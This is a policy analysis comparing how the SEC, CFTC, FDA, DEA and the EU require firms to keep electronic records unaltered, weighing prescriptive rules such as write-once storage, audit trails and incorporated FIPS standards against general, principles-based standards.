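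The SEC could not say how much the upgrade would cost the many firms that would adapt an existing system. It also said total savings might be smaller than hoped, because some firms had already merged their systems under its earlier interpretations and others might never change theirs.

### Whether an audit trail is itself a design

The Financial Services Institute's complaint that the audit trail is not technology-neutral has some support in the rule's text. If the intended outcome is that a firm can produce the original record, the SEC could have required only that. Instead it specified a time-stamped audit trail and listed what the trail must contain. Suppose a firm sent a copy of every finished record to an independent custodian, who would return it on request. The SEC could always get the original, but the firm would fail the audit-trail requirement unless it also logged each change,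 and the write-once requirement unless the custodian locked the copies.

The SEC left unclear whether the audit-trail alternative is a design standard or a performance standard. When it rejected the petitioners' general standard, it called "appropriate systems and controls" a design requirement and presented the audit trail as an outcome. Later in the same release, in its analysis of small firms, it said it had considered and rejected "performance rather than design standards" like the CFTC's. As economists use the terms, the duty to recreate an original is a performance standard. The list of what the audit trail must contain is closer to a design standard, though a loose one that many products could meet.

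One of the SEC's replies was that the audit trail is optional. This reply is weak because a firm that keeps electronic records must use either the trail or write-once storage, and the SEC estimated that 95 per cent of broker-dealers keep electronic records. These firms could go back to paper or microfilm, but a large broker could hardly run on either.

A better defence is that the list mostly describes further results that investigators want. The custodian's copy would show that a ticket originally named customer A, but not who substituted customer B or when, which may be the important facts in a fraud case. On this reading, the rule requires four results and gives them a collective name. The name does little harm if the SEC interprets it broadly.

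Commissioner Hester Peirce, who had called the old rule a dinosaur, supported the amendment but doubted that the audit-trail alternative would last. In her SEC statement on the day of the vote, *Burying the Technologically Primitive WORM*, she recalled that many people had probably expected the write-once standard to last, yet the commission had to revisit it within six years. According to the trade publication FTF News, she hoped the term "audit trail" would stretch to cover future ways of reconstructing altered documents, but feared that "audit trail is to 2022 what WORM was to 1997".

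The 1997 and 2022 rules are more alike than the SEC acknowledged in its reply to the Financial Services Institute. Both times, the commission wrote the rule around technology that the industry already used and expected to keep using. The industry's trade body proposed write-once storage in the 1990s and later disowned that support. Four years of experience with the audit trail is also too short a test, because the 1997 rule lasted six years before the SEC reinterpreted it.

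But the two requirements constrain firms in different ways. The write-once requirement conflicted with business systems from the start because it forbade changing data, which every such system has to do. The audit-trail requirement allows changes and will become a burden only if firms adopt systems that cannot keep a history of changes or for which a history makes no sense. SIFMA raised an early case of this when it warned about reproducing every version, and the SEC responded by deleting the words about interim iterations before the rule took effect.

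Peirce's preference was also closer to the SEC's than the word "principles-based" suggests. She wanted a rule that stated the objective and let firms find the best technology, and said it would still ensure that firms could do what the commission expected of them under the audit trail. Such a clause might read: "A firm must be able to produce any required record as it was first made, and to show what changed, when and by whom." An examiner could test that as easily as the adopted text, and the custodian could comply by keeping a log in any form it liked. The SEC's argument against general standards does not apply to a clause like this. The adopted text's advantage is that vendors and compliance staff know what an audit trail is, and firms can buy one.

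### The rule in late 2026

The 2022 text is still in force, but there is little public evidence of how it has worked. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025), a filing that justifies the rule's paperwork to the White House budget office, estimates that each broker-dealer spends 254 hours a year preserving the records the rule requires of every firm, or 837,692 hours across the 3,298 broker-dealers registered in August 2025. Because the estimate per firm is the same whatever storage a firm uses, it does not show how many have moved to the audit trail. The SEC invited comments on the filing and received none.

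The filing also repeats the SEC's old claim that the rule is technology-neutral, stating that it sets only minimum standards and does not tie firms to storage that may become obsolete. Two sentences later, it describes the audit trail as an update to account for two decades of technological advances, but a technology-neutral rule would have had little need for such an update.

Rule 17a-4 returned to the SEC's rulemaking agenda in July 2026, but the entry concerns which records broker-dealers must keep, not the choice between write-once storage and an audit trail. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda*, a law firm's summary, describes the entry as a clarification of the phrase "business as such", which helps determine those records. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC might clarify or remove the phrase and had scheduled the proposal for October.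 A long crackdown on brokers who did business by text message and other channels that their firms did not archive prompted the entry. The agenda's dates are only guidelines, as Free Writings' *What's New on the SEC Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) points out, and the SEC would have to take public comments on any proposal before changing the rule.

The industry would like the SEC to go further. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* asks the SEC to stop requiring promises from third parties, which it says discourage firms from using modern cloud services. It also asks for a safe harbour, meaning protection from penalties, for firms with reasonable policies and procedures, and complains of more than 90 settlements and over $2.2 billion in penalties for what it calls technical violations. The safe harbour request grew out of cases about missing messages. If the SEC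 extended it to altered records, a broker that could not recreate a changed order ticket could argue that its procedures had been reasonable, and the examiner's simple test would no longer decide the case.

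## The CFTC rule of 2017 and the case for a general standard

Regulation 1.31, the petitioners' model, governs how firms in the futures and swaps markets keep the records that other CFTC rules require. The CFTC adopted a write-once requirement in 1999, two years after the SEC, to keep the two regimes consistent. Industry groups later petitioned the CFTC to drop it. The commission proposed a new text in January 2017, received sixteen comment letters, all broadly favourable, and adopted a final rule in May by a vote of two to none.

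Regulation 1.31 covers a more varied group than the SEC's broker-dealer rule. It applies to anyone who must keep records under US derivatives law, including brokers, swap dealers, exchanges, clearing houses and ordinary companies that use derivatives in their business (commercial end-users). Electricity utilities and rural power cooperatives wrote to the CFTC through their trade bodies. Storage that suits a futures exchange may be impractical for a cooperative with a handful of contracts, so the CFTC had more reason than the SEC to avoid naming a technology.

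### What the CFTC removed and what it put in

Under the old rule, a firm had to keep each electronic record in its native file format, the one in which it was first created, and use write-once storage. It also had to hire an outside technical consultant, who filed representations with the CFTC about access to the firm's records. The CFTC (2017) removed all three requirements, along with a fourth for an "audit system" like the SEC's.

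In their place, the rule says that a firm must keep records "in a form and manner that ensures the authenticity and reliability" of those records. A firm with electronic records must also have "appropriate systems and controls" to the same end. The rule lists three things that these must include:

- systems that maintain the security, signatures and data needed to ensure that records are authentic;
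- systems that can produce the records on request and keep them available in an emergency;
- an up-to-date inventory of every system that holds information needed to find or produce records.

The CFTC confirmed that existing methods remained valid, so firms that already used write-once storage could keep using it. The CFTC expected the new rule to cost nobody anything and to save many firms money. It did not quantify the savings, and no commenter supplied data on costs or benefits.

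### What dropped out of the proposal

The CFTC had planned to replace the audit system with written policies and procedures, including staff training and regular monitoring. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association warned that the burden might deter some companies from trading derivatives. Fund managers' associations said that a training requirement did not belong in a principles-based rule. The CFTC dropped the proposed requirement for written procedures, reasoning that the rule's other obligations were "clearly defined" and made it unnecessary. It added that a firm ignores those obligations "at its peril", and that registered firms still had a separate duty to supervise their business.

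The final rule therefore contains neither the old audit system nor its intended replacement. An examiner can ask a futures broker for its inventory of systems, but Regulation 1.31 does not require the broker to document how it protects its records from alteration.

The other deletion was the phrase "chain of custody", a legal term for the documented history of who has held a piece of evidence. Several trade bodies objected that this was a courtroom standard and did not translate into instructions for a computer system. SIFMA added that the phrase was redundant, because the draft definition of a record already included data on "how, when, and, if relevant, by whom" the record was created, accessed or modified. The CFTC agreed and removed the phrase.

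But the CFTC also rewrote the definition. In the final version, an electronic record includes any record of a correction, the data needed to search and display the record, and all data "describing how and when" it was created, formatted or modified. The CFTC removed the words "by whom" without explaining why. It had deleted "chain of custody" because the definition made the phrase redundant, but that redundancy depended on the words "by whom".

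### How far the rule differs from the SEC's

The CFTC says that none of this changed what firms have to do. In the explanation published with the rule, it said that firms must still maintain "a comprehensive audit trail for all electronic regulatory records", which it called vital to supervision and enforcement. It reasoned that write-once storage had never let firms overwrite anything, so each correction produced a new version and every version was kept. In the CFTC's view, the new definition restated that duty without requiring the storage technology.

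If so, the CFTC's general standard has roughly the same effect as the SEC's 2022 rule, which lists what an audit trail must contain. The two rules still differ when applied to the order ticket that user 417 changed from customer A to customer B.

| Question about the ticket | SEC audit-trail alternative | Text of Regulation 1.31 |
|---|---|---|
| When did it change? | The trail must show the date and time | Data describing "when" are part of the record |
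| Who changed it? | The trail must show the individual, if applicable | No express requirement |
| What did it say before? | The firm must be able to recreate the original | Any record of the correction is part of the record, with no express duty to recreate the original |
| Did anyone delete it? | The trail must show deletions | No express duty to log deletions, though the firm must keep the ticket for five years |

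The definition also refers to data "produced and stored electronically". Suppose a firm's order system overwrites old values and logs nothing. The firm could argue that it has kept all the data its system produced about changes, because there was none. The CFTC would reply that a ticket anyone can overwrite without trace is neither authentic nor reliable, and that it had explained in 2017 that firms must keep an audit trail. The CFTC would probably win, since the firm also failed to keep the original ticket for the required five years. But the argument would depend on the meaning of "authentic" and "reliable" and on an explanation outside the text of the rule, whereas the firm would have no such argument under the SEC's rule.

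A cautious compliance officer who reads the CFTC's explanation will buy much the same software for either regulator. Neither rule requires firms to keep drafts from before a document became a required record. The CFTC changed its definition to make this clear, and the SEC clarified the same point five years later. Sidley judged the SEC's audit-trail proposal "still more prescriptive" than the CFTC's rule. Its wording is more prescriptive, but the difference in practice is greatest for a firm that reads the CFTC's text narrowly or never reads the explanation.

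### The trade associations' case

In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(f)* (2017), the five associations asked the SEC for "a rigorous retention standard that is technology-neutral". They argued that the CFTC's reform did little for their members unless the SEC made a matching change. A firm that was regulated by both agencies and kept its records together still had to put all of them on write-once storage. They also said the SEC's rule was slowing adoption of communication tools that investors were asking for.

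SEC staff wanted to know what firms would use instead of write-once storage. Four of the associations answered in an addendum, SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(f)* (2018), which described three controls already built into ordinary business systems. Access controls limit employees to the records their job requires. Lifecycle controls prevent anyone, including administrators, from deleting a record before its expiry date. Audit logs record changes. If a firm also backs up its live system to a second one, a later edit to the original does not reach the backup, and the log shows that the two copies differ.

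The best practical argument for a general standard is that a firm can combine several imperfect protections and adjust the mix as its systems change, without the regulator having to predict which mix will work. The CFTC made the same point when it said that firms could adopt new technologies "without further Commission rulemaking". The SEC, by contrast, had to issue two interpretations and an amendment to keep its 1997 rule usable.

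The controls in the addendum are much stronger than the rule that the associations asked for. A system in which not even an administrator can delete a record early is close to write-once storage. The draft text attached to the petition required nothing so definite. It copied the CFTC's clause on appropriate systems and controls almost word for word, and added duties to index the records and store a duplicate separately. It left out the CFTC's definition of a record, which contained the duty to keep data about modifications. The associations praised the CFTC in the petition for still requiring an audit trail, but their draft did not mention one.

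The associations' cost evidence has a similar weakness. The petition estimated that a large firm's write-once system cost $10 million, plus $1.2 million a year, and the SEC later used these figures. Five months later SIFMA surveyed 25 member firms anonymously. Sixteen had installed a new system within three years, at an average cost of more than $6 million, and one had spent $39 million. Annual running costs averaged nearly $4 million, more than three times the petition's figure. The petition quoted a vendor charging $8,000 a year to serve as the outside party who promises to retrieve records, while the survey found an average above $80,000. The associations did not reconcile these numbers. Write-once storage was expensive by either set of figures, but that is no reason to prefer a general standard to an audit trail.

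Peirce's version of the case states the objective and leaves the technology to firms. It is better because it does not depend on the word "appropriate". According to FTF News, she accepted that for many firms "an audit trail might be the best solution", but thought that others, or firms a decade later, might find something more economical. An examiner could test her objective, which made it stricter than the petition's draft. Both positions are called "principles-based", but a regulator could accept hers and reject the associations'.

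### The SEC's objections and the replies

The SEC's main objection to "appropriate systems and controls", shared by Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, was that it lacked a specific test. In October 2022 remarks quoted by Regulatory Compliance Watch, she argued against imposing "only a high-level requirement" of this kind.

The SEC also thought that the phrase might add nothing to a broker-dealer's existing duties to keep each record for its retention period and provide a copy on request. If staff overwrite an order ticket, the firm has broken those duties whatever its controls were like, so it already needs controls good enough to prevent that.

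This second objection would also apply to the SEC's audit-trail alternative. If the basic duty to produce the original ticket already supplies a testable outcome, the SEC hardly needed to write one into that alternative. The more specific rule is useful because it puts a firm in breach earlier. Suppose an examiner finds a system that lets staff overwrite tickets and keeps no log, but cannot show that anybody has altered a ticket. The basic duty is of little use here, because the system has destroyed the evidence of any breach. Under the audit-trail rule, the firm is in breach that day. A general standard also adds something to the basic duty, because the examiner can act at once by saying that the controls are inappropriate. However, the firm can contest that charge, which it could hardly do under the audit-trail rule.

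A general standard is also harder to satisfy on paper while defeating its purpose, an advantage the SEC did not discuss. If a script edits tickets under a system account and the audit trail names no person, a regulator with a general standard can simply say the records are unreliable.

The SEC seems to have seen some value in this, because it included a general standard in its specific one. The last element of the audit trail covers anything else needed to keep a record authentic and reliable, in almost the same words as the CFTC's clause. A broker-dealer that chooses the audit trail must therefore meet the CFTC's test as well as the SEC's specific ones, and the dispute between the agencies is about whether the general standard is enough alone.

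Firms have the most reason to worry about whether their systems comply, and the CFTC did little to help them find out. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which runs much of the infrastructure for settling US securities trades, asked it to confirm that the corporation's storage method was acceptable. The CFTC declined, saying that a technology-neutral rule should not endorse any system. The CFTC had also asked whether it should regularly publish guidelines on technical standards. Only the Minneapolis Grain Exchange answered, saying that changing guidelines would raise costs, and the CFTC dropped the idea. If a record keeper as sophisticated as the corporation could not find out whether it complied, a small futures broker is unlikely to do better. But the CFTC could have answered, because a regulator can adopt a general standard and still respond to such questions.

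The industry's reaction to the 2022 rule suggests that it could accept a rule without the general standard. SIFMA (2022) applauded the amendment on the day of the vote, although the SEC had rejected the text SIFMA had proposed. Trade bodies often welcome partial concessions, so the statement is weak evidence of which wording firms would prefer.

### The SEC's softer rules of 2001

When the SEC rejected a general standard for broker-dealers, it had been applying less prescriptive rules to other firms for two decades. In 2001 it considered requiring write-once storage for investment advisers and investment companies (mostly mutual funds) and decided against it. Rules 204-2(g) and 31a-2(f) instead require these firms to have procedures that reasonably safeguard electronic records from loss, alteration and destruction and limit access to authorised people. The petition quotes the SEC's explanation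 that it had "not experienced any significant problems with funds or advisers altering stored records". The associations complained that the SEC had offered no evidence that advisers altered fewer records than brokers did. The complaint is fair, since the SEC reported only what it had happened to find.

The SEC gave a fuller explanation in its rule for transfer agents, the companies that keep the official list of who owns a company's shares. It had proposed write-once storage for them in 1999. The storage manufacturer EMC objected that a rule should require systems to produce copies that others could verify as authentic, rather than copies that nobody could change. EMC had a commercial interest in the rule, but the SEC would adopt the same distinction for brokers 21 years later. The SEC's *Recordkeeping Requirements for Transfer Agents* (2001) replaced write-once storage with what it called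 "goals-oriented" requirements. Systems must ensure the security and integrity of records, detect attempts to alter or remove them, and provide a way to recover altered, damaged or lost ones. An audit system must also readily show when a record changed and who changed it.

The petition grouped the transfer agent rule with the CFTC's and the advisers' rules as "principles-based" and claimed that its own draft closely matched all of them. But that rule is much closer to the 2022 audit-trail standard. Under the transfer agent rule, an examiner could alter a test entry in a shareholder list, check whether the system detects the change, and ask for the original entry to be recovered. The petition's draft did not require detecting alterations or recovering altered records.

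The SEC spared transfer agents because it saw less risk in them. It had found fewer altered records among them and had brought few enforcement actions over alteration. Transfer agents did not hold customers' funds, open accounts or recommend investments, so their staff had less to gain from rewriting a record. This suggests a sensible principle, that a regulator should choose a rule's wording according to the temptation to cheat. By that principle, the CFTC had a harder case to make than the SEC did for transfer agents. Futures brokers do hold customers' money and handle their orders, and the CFTC did not find in its release that they rarely alter records. It relied instead on the age of the old rule and the arrival of better technology.

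### Whether records fared worse

If general standards protected records poorly, evidence of this should have begun to appear by now. The advisers' and transfer agents' rules have been in force for 25 years and the CFTC's for nine. In rejecting the petition, the SEC argued from the wording of the rules and cited no instance of a record altered under the CFTC's standard. The large penalties of recent years mostly concern missing messages, which no wording of a storage rule would have preserved.

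However, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the standards work. A successful alteration in a system with poor logs leaves nothing to find, so the least protective rule may also produce the fewest known cases. In the same passage as its finding about transfer agents, the SEC noted that it generally did not inspect them for financial and sales practice problems, so it would have found less. Both of its 2001 findings also describe the years before the softer rules existed, so they explain why the SEC chose those rules but cannot show how well the rules worked.

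The CFTC's standard has also had little independent testing at the firms where alteration of records matters most. Some futures brokers are also broker-dealers, and those that kept their records together had to go on using write-once storage until the SEC's amended rule took effect in 2023. For the first five years of the CFTC's general standard, the SEC's prescriptive rule determined how these firms stored their records. Nobody appears to have made a useful comparison of the two kinds of rule, which would need similar groups of firms under each and examiners who tested both groups in the same way.

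The SEC's decision to revise its rule for transfer agents is the closest thing to a judgment on a softer rule. On 1 September 2026 it proposed a broad rewrite of its transfer agent rules, which would modernise the provisions on electronic recordkeeping, according to its fact sheet, *Proposed Transfer Agent Rule Modernization*. Jones Day's *Recordkeeping in the Blockchain Era* (2026) reports that the proposal uses technology-neutral language and would expressly allow transfer agents to keep the shareholder list on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. In *SEC Commissioner Peirce on Proposed Transfer Agent Rules*, Peirce, who was preparing to leave the commission, supported the proposal and asked the public whether it was flexible enough for future developments.

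The proposal does not read as a retreat from the 2001 wording. In its introduction, the SEC's *Transfer Agent Rules* (2026) criticizes the rules as a whole for dating from the late 1970s and early 1980s, without mentioning the electronic storage provisions the SEC added in 2001. It adds that the rules do not address cybersecurity, disaster recovery or operational risk, and that transfer agents now do far more than they once did. It does not cite falsified electronic records as a reason for the changes.

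## Putting the outcome in law and the technology in a technical standard

The CFTC considered publishing guidelines on technical standards alongside its general duty, but dropped the idea in 2017. Other regulators have built their rules around such a document. In principle, firms then know exactly what to buy, and legislators don't have to debate technical details such as hash functions. Much depends in practice on the wording of the law's reference to the document.

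The complete arrangement has four steps. A legislature or agency writes the required outcome into law, for example that anyone checking a stored record must be able to detect changes to it. A standards body or technical agency publishes a method, such as signing each record with a particular algorithm. An accredited assessor tests a product or service against that publication and issues a certificate, so the regulator does not have to judge the cryptography. When the method weakens, the body that published it issues a new edition, assessors start testing against that edition, and the law stays the same.

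### Drug records: guidance in place of a standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, in March 1997, a month after the SEC adopted its write-once rule. Part 11 applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as a drug factory's batch records. FDA calls those rules "predicate rules."

Part 11 requires firms to validate that their systems work as intended, limit access to authorised people, and keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". A later entry must not hide an earlier one. If people outside the firm control access to the system, the firm must add protections such as encryption or digital signatures. But Part 11 names no algorithm and sets up no certification scheme. Ofni Systems, whose *21 CFR 11.10(e)* explains the audit-trail clause,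 advertises a "21 CFR 11 compliant audit trail", but that claim of compliance is the vendor's own judgement.

FDA supplied the detail in guidance, which does not bind firms and which the agency can change without a rulemaking. *Understanding 21 CFR Part 11*, a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, reports that firms complained that the rule, as FDA first enforced it, raised costs, discouraged new technology and did little for public health. In February 2003 FDA withdrew its earlier compliance guide and began to re-examine the rule (FDA, 2003). In final guidance that September, the agency said it would read Part 11 narrowly and would not enforce its requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying during the re-examination. It also made allowances for systems that were running before the rule took effect on 20 August 1997. The predicate rules still applied,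 so a factory that destroyed a batch record still broke the law.

FDA expected to amend Part 11 afterwards but has not rewritten the controls. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the government's online text of the rule, still gives March 1997 as its source as of August 2026. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), which the vendor updated in August 2026, confirms that the 2003 enforcement policy still stands and covers only those four areas. FDA has also issued newer guidance on how firms should test software.

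The guidance let FDA respond to complaints quickly, but FDA used it mostly to suspend parts of the law and hardly at all to update a method. Part 11 requires an audit trail, but a compliance officer who also reads the guidance will learn that FDA does not intend to enforce that clause. Pharmaceutical Technology's *End 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion*, a trade article on the 2003 draft, reported that many people in the industry welcomed the change. They probably did not expect a temporary policy to last 23 years. FDA could also withdraw the guidance as easily as it withdrew the earlier guide.

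### Prescriptions: standards with dates on them

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which regulates controlled drugs such as opioids, comes closer to the four-step model. Its March 2010 rule lets doctors prescribe these drugs electronically. A fraudster can change a stored prescription from 10 tablets to 100 and sell the other 90, so the rule requires pharmacy software either to digitally sign and archive each prescription on receipt or to be able to receive and archive one that is already signed. If someone later edits the archived copy, the signature no longer matches.

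The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, specifies the method in its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). According to the eCFR, the signature must comply with FIPS 186-3 and the hash with FIPS 180-3. The cryptographic module, which computes signatures and holds the private key, must be "at least FIPS 140-2 Security Level 1 validated".

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) describes how independent, accredited laboratories test each cryptographic module. The programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, then reviews their findings and validates the module. It has validated more than 5,000 modules. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) added a third-party audit of the whole prescribing or pharmacy application.

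DEA tied each standard to a specific dated edition. Its list, in eCFR's *Incorporation by reference*, contains seven publications with editions from 2000 to 2009, including a draft from December 2008, and DEA has not amended it since March 2010. eCFR's *Requirements for systems used to process digitally signed orders* shows that the rules for wholesale drug orders, in the same part of the regulations, still name the earlier FIPS 186-2 and 180-2. A pharmacy's signatures must therefore follow one edition when it buys a drug and another when it dispenses the drug.

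NIST replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3 in 2019 (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*), and in April 2022 it stopped accepting new modules submitted under the old standard. In September 2026 it moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a "historical" list, though it still supports the use of historical modules in existing systems. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) examines the move to the historical list from the buyer's side.

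A vendor who launches pharmacy software in 2027 must therefore choose between an old module with a historical certificate, which fits the words of DEA's rule, and a new one with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, which the rule does not mention. The phrase "at least" might cover the newer standard, although it more naturally refers to the security level. The clause on drug orders lacks that phrase and requires a module to be "FIPS 140-2, Level 1 validated". The practical risk is probably small, because DEA would gain nothing by punishing a firm for using the newer module, but the rule's technical reference has created the kind of uncertainty that such a reference should prevent.

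DEA amended the same part in October 2025 to let firms enrol online, rather than on paper, for its drug-ordering system, but it did not update the list of standards. The change took 32 months from its proposal in February 2023, although DEA received only eight comments, most of them favourable.

### Why a new edition does not bind

DEA's problem comes from the law on incorporation by reference, the practice of making an outside publication compulsory in a US federal rule without reprinting it. Agencies must follow 1 CFR part 51 when they do this. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each incorporation to the approved edition and states, "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included."

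The procedure enforces that limit. An agency must state the title, date and edition of the publication in its rule and obtain approval from the Director of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. According to the handbook of the Office of the Federal Register, the Director will "kill and return the document" if an agency submits a final rule without that approval. To adopt a later edition, the agency must publish notice of the change and amend its regulation, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

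This limit has a good reason. If a rule automatically followed the latest edition, a committee outside government could change what the law requires, and firms might face penalties under a text that no official had approved. But the limit also removes much of the benefit of referencing a standard, because a rule that incorporates a dated edition is a prescriptive rule drafted by someone else. The sample clause in the table at the start, which required firms to follow "the current edition" of an imaginary standard, could not be adopted as a federal regulation under this procedure.

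Agencies can keep the standards in their rules current if they update them regularly. In 2025 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates pipelines, adopted more than 35 new or updated standards in a single rule, according to its *2025 IBR Standards Update Fact Sheet*. DEA has only seven to maintain, so its delay has as much to do with priorities as with part 51, although controlling drug diversion will always be more urgent for the agency than updating a list of cryptographic standards.

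### The EU: outcomes in the regulation, methods in implementing acts

The European Union has tried to avoid this problem in its 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS. Trust services issue, check or preserve electronic evidence, such as signatures and timestamps. A 2024 amendment added electronic archiving and electronic ledgers, two services that matter for record integrity. A ledger, in this sense, is a sequence of records that protects their contents and order.

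These services are optional, but a firm that uses them can gain an advantage in court. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), a court may not reject a record solely because it is electronic or because the firm did not keep it in a "qualified" archive. However, courts must presume the integrity and origin of a record from a qualified archive. In a contract dispute, for example, the other side would have to bring evidence that someone had altered the record, rather than the firm having to prove its integrity.

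A provider earns qualified status by commissioning a report from an accredited assessor and sending it to the national supervisory body. That body aims to decide within three months, and the provider may start offering the qualified service only once it appears on a public list. The European Commission published the EU's rules on accrediting the assessors in October 2025, as Biometric Update's *EU publishes three new implementing acts for EUDI Wallet* reported.

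The regulation contains almost nothing about technology. The technical details are in implementing acts, which the European Commission adopts after consulting a committee of member states, without a vote in the European Parliament. The Commission adopted separate acts for archives and ledgers on 16 December 2025. The table lists some of the legal outcomes alongside the methods in those acts.

| Service | Outcome in the regulation | Method in the 2025 act |
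|---|---|---|
| Archive | Protect records against loss and alteration, apart from changes of medium or format | Follow CEN/TS 18170:2025, a European specification for archives, with the Commission's changes |
| Archive | Keep records intact and legible after the original technology is out of date | Monitor the strength of the algorithms in use and take measures if one becomes unsuitable |
| Archive | Give users a signed, automated report confirming that a record has the presumption of integrity | Keep the archive's signing key in a certified device |
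| Ledger | Keep entries in a unique chronological order | Link entries with lists or trees of hashes, using SHA-256 or stronger |
| Ledger | Make any later change immediately detectable | Use signatures or seals backed by qualified certificates |

A presumption of compliance links the two columns. If a provider follows the act, the supervisory body should presume that it meets the regulation. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2532* (2025), the archiving act, states in its introduction that a provider "may still rely on other practices" to show compliance. A provider with a better method can therefore use it at once, if it is willing to prove that the method meets the regulation. Pharmacies do not have this option under DEA's rule.

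Most references in the two acts carry a date or version number, as they would in the United States. One exception is the list of approved cryptographic algorithms published by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The acts cite that list without an edition, which normally means the current one, so the agency can probably retire a weak algorithm without the Commission amending the acts. The acts also accept modules with a FIPS 140-3 certificate at level 3, but only until the end of 2030.

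The EU's difficulty so far has been listing the standards on time. The 2024 amendment gave the Commission until 21 May 2025 to do so. *eIDAS-forordningen*, from the Norwegian EU legislation tracker Europalov, dates the draft ledger act to 5 September, more than three months after the deadline, and the Commission adopted it nearly seven months late. During the delay, the law set outcomes, but there was no agreed way to show that a service achieved them.

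Even then, the specialist standard for ledgers was not ready. CEN, the European standards committee, published it only in March 2026, according to *March 2026* (2026), a notice from the standards seller iTeh Standards. Meanwhile, the Commission had added its own details to a general standard for trust services. The text, which iGrant.io reproduces in *eIDAS*, is precise about hash functions, but the clause it adds on detecting changes requires providers to "ensure the immediate detectability" of any change, which repeats the outcome already set in law. The Commission will have to amend the act if it wants the CEN standard to have legal effect.

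The archiving and ledger articles have not changed since 2024, and the acts made under them are still in their first version. The Commission has said that it should review them as technology develops, but it has not yet done so. The EU's design is therefore promising in theory but has no record of timely revision.

### The case for splitting the rule

The strongest argument for this approach is that the law can stay stable without being vague. The EU's article on ledgers does not mention hashes, so it would not need to change if SHA-256, or hashing altogether, were replaced. A general standard such as the CFTC's rule has the same advantage, but firms under that rule cannot get anyone to tell them whether their system is adequate, whereas an EU provider can look up the act.

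The approach also lets a regulator rely on outside expertise. DEA's investigators know about drug diversion, and the agency has no reason to employ specialists in signature algorithms. A small pharmacy can likewise ask its vendor for a certificate number without knowing how a signature works.

Many products can also share one technical check. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the world's software uses, has a single validated module, and vendors can now obtain certificates in their own names for the unchanged version (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*).

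### Delay and the certification queue

An updated standard does not help a firm until assessors have certified products that follow it. Hurst gives a recent measure of the gap. OpenSSL released new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, and its validated module received a certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. Of 854 FIPS 140-3 records that he examined in December 2026, only 23 covered either of the two main new algorithms. Browsers already use one of them, while firms that must use validated modules have had to wait. (NIST's plan for replacing the older algorithms is in Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*.)

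Certification would be slow for any new family of algorithms, so 19 months may overstate the ordinary delay. But NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an archived page from 2020, already reported a "significant backlog". After certification, a pharmacy still depends on its vendor to build the new module into the product and release an update.

Under a US rule that incorporates a standard, the delays from the standard, the rule amendment, certification and the vendor add up. A write-once rule avoids most of them because any suitable lock is acceptable.

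### Who writes the standard and who can read it

Standards bodies draw many of their experts from the companies that will have to follow the standard, since few other people know the subject or can spare the time. Those companies may prefer a method they already sell or can adopt cheaply. In pipeline regulation, for example, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, writes safety standards that federal regulators then make compulsory.

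Government authorship removes that conflict but can bring others. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a post on the security blog 808bits, lists Dual_EC_DRBG among the flawed components that reached customers in validated modules. NIST had standardised this random number generator, but withdrew it after reports that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. Record integrity standards could also be captured, though this danger is harder to demonstrate than to describe. The most practical safeguard is for the regulator to edit what it adopts. The Commission did so with the archiving specification, adding duties such as quarterly vulnerability scans and a month's notice to the supervisor before any change. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, lobbied for its own changes at that stage, but did so in a public position paper,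 *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025).

A separate complaint is that people may have to pay to read the rules. NIST's standards are free, so anyone can read what DEA requires, but CEN and the International Organization for Standardization sell most of theirs. The Commission's archiving act contains sentences such as "The requirements of CEN/TS 18170, clause 6.1 shall apply", which readers cannot interpret without buying the specification. The price is small for an archiving company that already has to pay an assessor, but customers whose records are in the archive also have an interest in knowing the rules.

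In the United States, petitioners asked the government to stop agencies from incorporating any standard that the public could not read online for free. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) did not go that far, but it required agencies to put more information about the incorporated material in the introductions to their rules. Some publishers have partly met the petitioners' demand. The American Petroleum Institute, for instance, offers free read-only copies of its key standards.

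### Certificates as proof

According to the 808bits article, a FIPS validation covers one module, at an exact version and in a particular configuration. It does not cover the application that calls the module, the people who can log in or the way a firm manages its keys. For a prescription, the validation shows that the module computes signatures correctly, but the signature will be just as valid if a clerk typed 100 tablets instead of 10 before the software signed the record.

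Buyers may not use the product in the form that the laboratory tested. The same article cites a sales engineer who said that more than 90 per cent of customers who bought one vendor's certified hardware ran it with FIPS mode turned off. The figure is weak because it comes from one employee's remark about one vendor, but an examiner who asked those customers only for a certificate would not learn whether FIPS mode was on.

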